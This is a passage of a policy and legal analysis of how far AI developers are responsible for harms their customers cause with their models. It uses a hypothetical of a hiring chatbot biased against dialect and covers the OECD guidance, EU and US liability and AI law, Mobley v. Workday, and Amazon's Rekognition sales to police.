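A lab with thousands of business customers cannot investigate each of them. The OECD recognises that a supplier of general-purpose AI may be linked to harms caused by hundreds or thousands of customers, and advises such companies to start with the general areas where serious harm is most likely. Within those areas, a lab could use a short questionnaire or warning signs to pick out customers for closer study. Hiring is an obvious area to include because the OECD lists software that sorts CVs as an example of a potentially high-risk use.

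The severity of a harm has three parts. Scale is how grave the harm is, and the OECD's examples include an AI system that helps set prison sentences. Scope is how far the harm reaches, as when biased recommendations lead a government to cancel financial aid for thousands of families. Irremediability is how hard it is to restore people to their earlier position, and the OECD's example is a chatbot that recommends self-harm. The OECD weighs severity together with likelihood, while the United Nations text puts severity first and gives priority to harms that delay would make impossible to repair.

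The harm from the employers' shortlist is smaller in scale than a prison sentence, though losing a job can be serious. Its scope is much larger than any single employer would suppose, because several thousand businesses apply the same penalty. It is also difficult to remedy, since employers fill the jobs within weeks. The dialect experiments suggest the harm is fairly likely, although they do not show its size in current products. Together, these facts should put hiring high on a lab's list of priorities.

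That might still leave hiring below weapons, child abuse and suicide for years. The OECD expects companies to move on to lesser harms once they have dealt with the worst, but a lab may never finish with the worst. As a partial safeguard, companies should set targets with dates and be able to show that their ranking is credible. The OECD suggests that they consult affected people about the ranking and publish the reasons for it. A lab that did so would at least have to say openly that it was dealing with other harms before hiring.

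Having many customers also gives a lab influence. The OECD uses the term "control points" for places in a supply chain where a few companies deal with many others, and it mentions suppliers of foundation models (large models that others build on) as likely examples.

### Repurposed tools

Under the guidance, a company should consider harms from both the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse of its system. The OECD warns that people can use even a harmless design to cause harm. It uses two versions of one story to illustrate how far a supplier is responsible for such harm.

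A company sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and flags those who often criticise their employer. A warehouse business buys it and uses the results to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The buyer already had a reported record of fines for union-busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the supplier contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people, the product lacked adequate safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely.

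In the other version, an academic institution gets the same software for a study of productivity but also secretly uses it on its own staff. The supplier did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated use was unlikely to hurt anyone and nothing suggested the institution was a risky customer. Under the OECD's definitions, the supplier would presumably still be directly linked to the harm and should press the institution to stop.

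This reasoning fairly protects a supplier whose customer deceives it. But it also makes a supplier's status as a contributor depend partly on what it could have foreseen, even though a contributor owes remedy for harm it did not foresee. A lab that wants to avoid owing remedy for an unanticipated use would therefore do better to argue that it never contributed than to admit contributing and plead ignorance. The verdict on the academic institution is also rather generous to the supplier, because the software had the same weak safeguards in both versions and secret monitoring of staff is a predictable use of a tool built to monitor staff.

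### The employers' shortlist under the test

The employers cause the harm to the applicants, because they decide whom to interview. Because they are small, they need to do less checking, but they are still responsible and cannot pass that responsibility back to the lab. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights confirms in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that businesses must respect human rights when they use AI systems that others developed. The OECD also wants larger companies to help small customers with their due diligence, so the lab could reasonably give the employers a simple test or a plain warning.

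The lab is at least directly linked to the lost interviews, because its customers used its product to do the harm. But it does not cause them, because applicants lose interviews only when an employer acts on the ranking.

It is harder to say whether the lab contributes to the harm. Under a literal reading of the OECD's definition, it may contribute from the first day, because the model's bias and the employer's trust in the ranking together keep the applicant off the shortlist. The two surveillance stories suggest that a supplier contributes only if it had reason to expect harm from the intended use or from the customer, and this narrower reading is probably closer to what the OECD meant. Still, the academic institution misused software that worked as designed, whereas the employers did not know the ranking they received was faulty. That is a reason to judge the lab more strictly than the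 seller of the surveillance software.

In the case most favourable to the lab, it tested the chatbot for dialect bias before release, found little, and never promoted it for hiring. On the narrower reading, the lab is only linked to the harm, and owes the applicants an effort to influence the employers. It would be more than linked if its sales staff presented the chatbot as a quick way to sort applications, because hiring would then be an intended use and the lab would be encouraging employers to use it that way. Skipping the dialect test would also count against the lab, because earlier findings on speech recognition gave it a reason to test, and omissions count as conduct. Selling a business account to a recruitment firm with a known record of discrimination would count against it too.

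A company linked to harm most clearly becomes a contributor to it by ignoring repeated reports. The OECD gives the example of the company that bought labelled medical images. If that company keeps buying from the supplier and does nothing about the workers' distress, its link to the harm may turn into a contribution over time. The same would apply to a lab that receives complaints from applicants and test results from researchers but keeps supplying the employers with an unchanged model. The lab needs time to check a first report, but if it has received ten and investigated none, it has in effect decided to let the harm continue.

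The OECD doesn't specify a number of reports or a deadline, so people will disagree about when the change happens. A lab might object that the published experiments tested other companies' models, or older versions of its own. That would be a good reason to run the test on its current model rather than do nothing.

A lab that responded properly could remain merely linked to the harm even if some of the bias survived. Awkwardly, applicants who lost the same interviews because of equally biased chatbots would have a claim against a careless lab but not a careful one. The standards give labs a reason to respond to reports, but they leave some people with a claim only against their would-be employer.

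### Remedy for the applicants

The OECD says remedy should, where possible, put people in the position they would have been in without the harm. It mentions restoring what they lost, paying compensation, providing medical, legal or social help, acknowledging the wrong or apologising, and guaranteeing that the harm will not recur.

Restoring what the applicants lost is up to the employers, who could invite them to apply for the next vacancy. Compensation is hard to calculate because each applicant lost a chance of a job, and nobody knows how good that chance was. The lab is best placed to prevent a recurrence. If it contributed to the harm, it should also cooperate in the other remedies, for instance by telling business customers that past rankings may have been unfair and explaining how to recheck them. A lab that is only linked to the harm should use its leverage to get the employers to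 provide remedy themselves.

The United Nations also expects companies to run or join a complaints procedure that is open to anyone their business may harm, including people who are not customers. Among other things, the procedure should have a clear timetable, and the people it serves should know about it and be able to trust it. Complaints also help with monitoring, because a pattern in them can reveal a fault that no single complaint would. A form on the lab's website would do little for the applicants, who don't know that a chatbot ranked them. The lab's terms of use could require employers to tell applicants about the chatbot and where to complain. Some employers would comply, even though the lab would have trouble checking thousands of them.

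### Criticism of the 2026 guidance

OECD Watch, a network that represents civil society at the OECD, campaigned for two years for strong guidance on AI and was disappointed with the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance does not set out, with worked examples, the wide range of harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment. It also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users of AI, or repressive governments as possible misusers. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that trade unions also complained about the missing risks. They wanted specific recommendations on labour rights and an acknowledgement that collective agreements can help to regulate AI.

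The OECD deliberately left out a full catalogue of harms so that its guidance would not go out of date. This is sensible for general-purpose models, because any list would soon be incomplete. But the critics have a point, because a company can more easily say it never thought of a harm that no official text describes. The omission matters less in hiring, because the guidance names CV-sorting.

OECD Watch's remaining criticism is that the guidance only hints at the gaps in other standards, particularly on remedy and on consulting affected people. The OECD's comparison, which lists related provisions in other laws and frameworks for each step, supports this. It has 18 entries for identifying harms but only seven for remedy, and the EU's AI Act is not among the seven. The guidance fills a gap on remedy, which OECD Watch acknowledges by recommending that campaigners use the text in complaints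 on behalf of victims.

A lab can ignore a voluntary standard. The UN Working Group sees a recent shift from voluntary guidelines on AI to binding rules, and some laws now require due diligence. Even so, a voluntary standard can cover harms that legislators have not thought of, and it can apply to a lab's customers in many countries. Petterson values the guidance as the only government-backed framework that covers the whole AI supply chain, so that the lab and the employers can work from the same text.

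Governments that support the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies maintain offices called National Contact Points, where any person or organisation can file a complaint about a company's conduct anywhere in the world. A charity could file one on behalf of many applicants. The office offers mediation, must publish a final statement and may make recommendations, but it cannot order the lab to pay anyone. Still, a public statement that the lab had ignored repeated reports would be awkward for it, especially with customers who must do their own due diligence.

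## What liability, discrimination and AI law require

Unlike a National Contact Point, a court can order a lab to pay compensation. Whether it would do so for applicants left off the employers' shortlist depends on which law they rely on. Product liability law deals with injuries from defective goods, discrimination law with unequal treatment, and the EU's AI Act with how companies build and supervise AI. Because these laws were developed for different problems, a rejected applicant can be left without a claim under any of them.

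### Foreseeable misuse and the acts of others

A manufacturer cannot assume that customers will follow the instructions. People stand on chairs to reach high shelves, so a chair maker should build a seat that can take the weight, but it need not design for someone who climbs the backrest. Many American courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, and the lack of that alternative leaves the product unsafe.

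The legal test is whether a careful maker would have expected the use, so a lab gains little by showing that it never thought about hiring. Pasting forty job application letters into a chatbot and asking for a ranking is more like standing on a chair, which a careful maker would expect, than climbing its backrest.

The lab might reply that the applicant lost the interview because of the employer's decision, not the chatbot. Lawyers call such a later cause an intervening act, and Hart and Honoré's argument about free and informed choices is one account of when it should excuse the earlier party. The American Law Institute's 2010 Restatement on physical and emotional harm instead holds a careless party liable for the harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. If a lab was careless because it ignored the likelihood that employers would rank applicants with its chatbot,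 an employer who does so does not excuse the lab. The lab has a much better defence if the use was bizarre or the customer took trouble to hide it.

### The American duty to warn after sale

A seller's duties can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement on products liability, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger that came to light later, even if the product was not defective when it was sold. The duty applies only if a reasonable seller would give the warning, which requires all of the following:

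1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify those who need the warning and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

A lab that hosts its chatbot has contact details for most regular users and could show a notice whenever someone pastes in a batch of job letters. Few manufacturers have been able to warn customers as easily or precisely. A lab that released an open-weight model cannot reach its users this way.

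Not every state recognises the duty in Section 10, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A duty to warn also does not oblige the seller to look for dangers. Courts have traditionally expected makers of prescription drugs to keep testing and monitoring after sale, but they have not generally expected this of other manufacturers.

Applicants left off the employers' shortlist would probably get nothing under section 10, mainly because a lost interview is neither an injury nor damage to property. The duty would matter more if a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to people who write hesitant English. Zhou and her colleagues found that such people get worse answers to writing tasks, which is a reason to check medical answers too.

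### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

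Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, confirm that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that companies providing AI systems are manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the contents of an e-book. A lab may well argue that a chatbot's answer is only information. That argument seems weak when the fault lies in how the software produces its answers, but courts have yet to rule on it.

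The European Union Directive treats misuse fairly strictly. Under its recitals, foreseeable use includes whatever may result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes would therefore not make a dangerous chatbot safe. Under Article 13, a manufacturer owes the injured person no less because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from other liable companies afterwards.

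The most important change for labs is that they can be liable for defects that arise after release. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the European Union Directive, it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A product stays within its control for as long as it can supply updates, so a hosted chatbot stays within the lab's control for as long as the lab runs it.

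Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. It depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge throughout the period when the manufacturer controls the product, not on what the company knew. A lab could use this defence, but not for a fault that outside researchers had already published, even if the lab had not read their work. This is close to the view that a use stops being unanticipated once someone has reported it.

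It is less clear how the Directive applies to open-weight models. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. A large lab that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services may be acting commercially, in which case the exemption would not protect it.

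### Why discrimination alone is not enough

People can claim compensation under the Directive only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. Its recitals state that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

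The rejected applicants therefore have no claim under the Directive, even if they can clearly prove the bias. An applicant who became clinically depressed after hundreds of automated rejections would have suffered damage the Directive covers, but would still need to show that the chatbot was unsafe and caused the illness.

Discrimination can still help explain why a product is defective. Suppose a clinic's chatbot recognises the signs of a heart attack when patients describe them in standard English but not in a dialect. A patient who is physically injured because the chatbot wrongly reassured them can claim for the injury and any resulting loss of wages. The Directive gives labs a strong financial reason to look for unequal performance in medical advice, but almost none to do so in hiring. The applicants can also use other laws, including national discrimination law.

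The European Union's Product Liability Directive offers a useful model for dealing with evidence. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Rejected applicants need this kind of help at least as much as injured consumers do.

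### Intended purpose under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems, and a system is often high-risk because of its intended purpose. In the definition that the European Commission reproduces, this is the use the provider has in mind, as shown by the instructions, the technical documentation and "promotional or sales materials and statements". If a lab's terms of use forbid using the system for hiring but an advertisement shows a manager sorting CVs with it, the lab will therefore find it hard to maintain that hiring was never intended.

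Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they assess risks. This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The duty is weak for general-purpose AI because it applies only once a system is high-risk. If a lab's chatbot is not classed as high-risk, this rule does not require the lab to consider whether employers will misuse it for hiring, although that misuse is what would make it dangerous. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern.

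### Monitoring, correction and incident reports

When the high-risk rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to keep monitoring its AI system after release. The provider must have a written monitoring plan and run a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life, to establish whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the plan.

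Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 does not require the provider to tell or compensate people the system has already harmed.

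Deployers of high-risk systems also have duties under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, which may be the Act's most valuable provision for job applicants.

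Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Hiring software that illegally screened out an ethnic group could therefore cause a reportable incident without physically hurting anyone. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten if someone may have died and two for a widespread infringement (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must pass cases about fundamental rights to the bodies that enforce those rights.

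These deadlines suit sudden failures, such as one that causes a death, better than slow, statistical ones. Bias against a dialect emerges gradually from thousands of rankings, and there may be no particular day on which the provider became aware of it. A company could also delay the deadline by not looking for bias. The duty to monitor under Article 72 prevents this, so Article 73 will work for discrimination only if authorities also enforce that duty.

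### What applies now

Labs do not yet have to do any of this for hiring systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules that were due in August 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as toys. The postponement does not affect the Act's bans, such as the one on nudification apps.

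In the meantime, labs have duties as providers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Labs must document how they built and tested a model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Where applicable, the documentation must cover methods for detecting bias in the training data. But these basic duties do not require a lab to find out what employers do with its chatbot.

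Labs that train the most powerful models have extra duties. According to Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a lab that uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model must assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Under the voluntary code of practice for such models, an incident report includes any relevant patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Unequal hiring across thousands of employers could arguably be a systemic risk, since the Act's definition includes effects on fundamental rights. However, the code concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, so a lab could follow it without examining job letters.

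Teichmann defends the general division of labour. Labs control a model's design and can foresee its generic faults, while deployers control the setting and can see who might get hurt. This is sensible when the deployer is a hospital or a bank. Gardhouse and her co-authors, however, conclude that the Act does too little to ensure that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make fair decisions. They also argue that making providers disclose information does not solve the problem of many hands. Several thousand small employers would also struggle with disclosure, because a lab's information helps only those who can understand and use it.

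### The employer who becomes a provider

If someone changes the intended purpose of an AI system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 25* treats them as its provider, and they take on the high-risk duties. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* illustrates the rule with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If Microsoft forbade customers to use Copilot to filter job applications and someone at a company used it to screen CVs anyway, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, says such provisions could be a "massive time bomb".

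The lab's duties over the employers' shortlist depend largely on what it has told its customers. If it advertised the chatbot as a way to sort applications, hiring is an intended purpose, so the lab is the provider of a high-risk system and the employers are ordinary deployers. Once the rules apply, the lab must monitor the rankings and correct the penalty for dialect.

If the lab's terms clearly forbid using the model for hiring, employers who use it that way become providers under the Act. A florist who pasted in twelve applicants' letters to choose a delivery driver would then need a risk-management process, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and a monitoring plan. Few florists are likely to do this, and they cannot inspect the model's training or reduce its bias.

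The Act normally requires the original provider to help the new provider. Since the July amendments, this explicitly includes telling it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving it technical access for testing. But a lab does not have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore relieve the lab of the duty to tell the florist about a fault it already knows about.

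There is a reasonable case for this exception, because a lab that sincerely forbids a use should not have to prepare the paperwork for everyone who ignores the ban. But the exception depends only on what the lab has specified, so a lab with records of thousands of rankings a day gets the same protection as one that detects and blocks them. It would be better to limit the exception to labs that make a reasonable effort to enforce their own terms.

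The terms may also neither promote nor forbid using the system for hiring. The lab could then argue that the employers chose that purpose, and the employers could argue that a system meant for every use was also meant for hiring. Article 25 does not clearly settle the dispute.

The law is clearer if a software company builds a hiring product on the lab's model and sells it to the employers. That company is the provider, and it must have a written agreement with the lab covering the information and technical help it needs. Article 25 exempts most suppliers of free and open-source components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. It is less obvious how a lab could make such an agreement with everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

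### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law deals with the applicants' actual loss. In the United States, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, even if nobody meant to discriminate, when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. This doctrine covers practices like the dialect penalty, though an applicant would have to link the dialect to a protected characteristic such as race.

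*Mobley v. Workday*, before a federal court in California, is the leading case about the supplier of an AI hiring tool. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, including a feature that compares an applicant's skills with those the job requires. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this, and told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of their hiring decisions.

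In July 2024 the court let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers who had handed part of their hiring to its software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* reports the court's warning that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". But according to the summary of Judge Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court found that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use the tools in a discriminatory way, so the case rests on the tools' effects.

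In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify others with similar age claims so that they could join the suit, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. Workday then argued that the federal law against age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts had taken, according to HR Dive. The California court rejected that argument in March 2026.

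The ruling of 22 June 2026 matters most for suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that claims under California's employment discrimination law can go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The court also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were, because California law makes an agent directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. The court allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software used gaps for medical leave as a sign of disability. It threw out another plaintiff's new race claim because she had not asked permission to add it. It also struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools in its own hiring. In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on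 the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

A dispute over evidence in May 2026 may matter just as much for monitoring. The plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman and colleagues report that the court refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It refused even though Workday had published a fact sheet mentioning that it tested for bias. The court also found that Workday had no legal right to demand its customers' data on applicants, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

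Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This is understandable advice to a client, and confidentiality may make companies more willing to test. But it also lets a company tell the public that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who think it rejected them unfairly. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a European court can presume a defect when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

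The lab in the employers' shortlist is in a safer position than Workday. Workday sells a recruitment product, and employers allegedly delegated screening to it. The lab supplies a general chatbot that each employer chose independently to use for ranking, so it is hard to call the lab the employers' agent. A software company that turned the model into a screening tool would be much closer to Workday's position. The applicants' claims against the smallest employers may also be weak, because the main federal law against race discrimination in employment does not apply to businesses with fewer than 15 employees.

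### The federal retreat and Colorado's new law

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Maatman and colleagues report that in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close all investigations of this kind. A delivery driver whose complaint against Amazon was affected sued the EEOC, but a court ruled in November 2025 that she had no standing to challenge the decision. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing its guidance on AI in hiring, but it later deleted that guidance.

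The doctrine is still law, and people can bring their own cases. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts more private lawsuits and claims by state agencies. Private suits are a poor substitute for agency enforcement when people don't know what happened to them. An agency can find a pattern by investigating an employer's records, but an applicant needs some reason to suspect one before suing.

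Colorado's 2024 AI Act was meant to fill part of this gap by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

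Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It requires documentation and disclosure, and gives people certain rights over those decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, delays it. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* says that liability depends on a tool's intended use, so a lab that never intended its chatbot to be used for hiring would probably face little legal risk under the law.

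Holland & Knight (2026) explains that one provision of the law voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory acts involving these tools. A lab with more bargaining power than its customers therefore cannot use such a term to make them cover its fines. This protection is modest, but Article 25 of the AI Act has nothing like it for the florist.

### Should labs pay without fault?

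The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a British parliamentary report published in September, makes a broader complaint about shifted liability. The committee found that powerful AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which is a legal version of the argument from ability. It also called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments.

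The committee's complaint applies well to the employers' shortlist, because the florist can do almost nothing about a language model's biases. It applies less well to large deployers that know their field, such as hospitals or government departments, which can test a system on their own cases and may understand the risks better than the lab does. If a rule always sent liability back to the lab, these deployers would have less reason to be careful.

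Strict liability would go further than the committee's main proposals. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it with the rule in many places that a tiger's owner must pay for any injury the tiger causes, however careful the owner was. Applied to labs, it would close Matthias's responsibility gap, because a court could order compensation without finding anyone to blame. Victims would not have to find out what happened inside the company. The EU's lawmakers accept this reasoning for defective products and, in the European Union recitals, call liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing" the fair sharing of technological risk.

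Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, might discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies to compete with their own customers. The worry about open source is serious, because a lab that releases an open-weight model would be liable for uses it cannot see or stop. It could decide not to release the model, and then researchers could not examine it. The worry about competition is also plausible, because a lab that must pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to sell the finished hiring tool itself, so that it can control how people use it.

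How well strict liability would work depends on the harm. The case is fairly strong for physical injuries, because victims usually know they have been hurt and a court can put a value on the damage. It is weaker for unequal treatment in hiring, where strict liability would spare applicants from proving that the lab was careless but leave their main difficulties in place. They would still have to find out that a chatbot ranked them, get the evidence and show that they would otherwise have had an interview. Disparate-impact law already requires no proof of intent, and applicants face the same difficulties under it. A lab facing strict liability might also ban hiring uses in its terms of service and refuse any prompt that looked like a job application, including those from applicants who wanted help with their English.

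In the shortlist case, the law would probably do more good by requiring employers to tell applicants about the chatbot, and labs to disclose their bias tests when an applicant has a plausible claim. Neither rule requires deciding who was at fault. The EU has versions of both, but the notice rule for hiring does not apply until December 2027, and the disclosure rule covers only claims under a Directive that does not cover discrimination.

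## Three documented cases and how the companies responded

The next three cases are real, unlike the employers' shortlist. Amazon sold face recognition to US police, government staff used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, and people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children. The companies were involved to very different degrees. Amazon had sought out police customers, OpenAI probably did not know about the grants, and Grok's developer, xAI, already offered a mode for sexual content.

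### Amazon Rekognition and the police

Amazon launched Rekognition, an image-analysis service, in 2016. Businesses build it into their own software to label objects, read text in pictures or compare faces. Police forces used it to compare a suspect's photograph with a collection of mugshots. Amazon knew about this use from the start. The Guardian's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 28 lawmakers with mugshots, ACLU says* mentions revelations in May 2018 about how the company had been marketing the technology, and police forces were among the customers it had sought. Police work was therefore an intended purpose, and the later dispute was mostly about how officers should set up the software.

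Rekognition scores how alike two faces are and returns the pairs that score above a threshold. With a low threshold, it finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also more strangers who resemble them. The default threshold was 80 per cent. A score of 80 is easy to misread as an 80 per cent chance that the match is right.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested Amazon's facial recognition service on members of Congress. Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots* reports that the ACLU compared all 535 members with 25,000 public mugshots at the default setting, for $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members, just over 5 per cent, with people who had been arrested. The ACLU's lawyer Jacob Snow wrote in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018)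 that the 28 included men and women of all ages, from both parties.

The errors fell disproportionately on people of colour, who made up about 40 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress, according to Axios' *Facial recognition's racial bias problem* (2018). By those figures, the software wrongly matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the others. With only 28 errors, the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that wide would be fairly unlikely by chance.

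Several months before the test, the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, had written to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, according to the ACLU of Northern California. The caucus warned about how face surveillance could affect African Americans, undocumented immigrants and protesters. Six of its members were among the false matches. On the day the results came out, two members of Congress, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, demanded a meeting with Bezos, the ACLU said.

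An Amazon spokesperson responded to BuzzFeed News that Rekognition had helped to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. According to MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software*, the company also said that police should use the software only to "narrow the field", with officers making the final judgement. Amazon objected mainly to the threshold, saying that 80 per cent was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs but that it advised police to use at least 95 per cent. Matt Wood, an executive in Amazon's cloud business, then gave the recommended figure as 99 per cent. He wrote that Amazon had repeated the comparison at that level with more than 850,000 faces and got no false matches.

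Amazon was right that the threshold matters, and that a test without a human reviewer does not reproduce a police investigation. However, the setting it called unsuitable for police was the default for every customer. Amazon could have made 99 per cent the minimum for police accounts, but it only advised them to use it. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the best-known police customer, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a threshold.

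The police wanted more candidates because images from security cameras are often blurred, and a search with the threshold set at 99 per cent may return nobody. Officers can check the possible matches and discard the wrong ones, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the software selects strangers who look like the suspect, which makes them hard to tell apart. If the false matches include too many people of colour, officers will investigate too many innocent people of colour, even if they eventually clear them all.

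Amazon kept selling to police for almost two more years. During that time, outside audits measured unequal error rates in its analysis of faces, and the company disputed them. On 10 June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition and said it hoped Congress would pass suitable rules in that year. IBM had just abandoned general-purpose face recognition, and Microsoft said a day later that it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law. Congress passed no such law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice.

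The moratorium is narrower than it first appeared. Under Amazon's service terms, it covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, but not in searches for missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the US Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition. The project's stated purpose was to find things such as weapons and nudity in images and video. That need not involve comparing faces, so the moratorium may not cover it.

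No court or regulator had found Amazon at fault when it imposed the moratorium. It acted under public pressure, while its competitors were doing the same, and it can lift the moratorium whenever it likes. Amazon also did nothing for people whom police might already have investigated because of a false match. Any such people would have had trouble asking for help, since suspects often do not learn that face recognition led the police to them.

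### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

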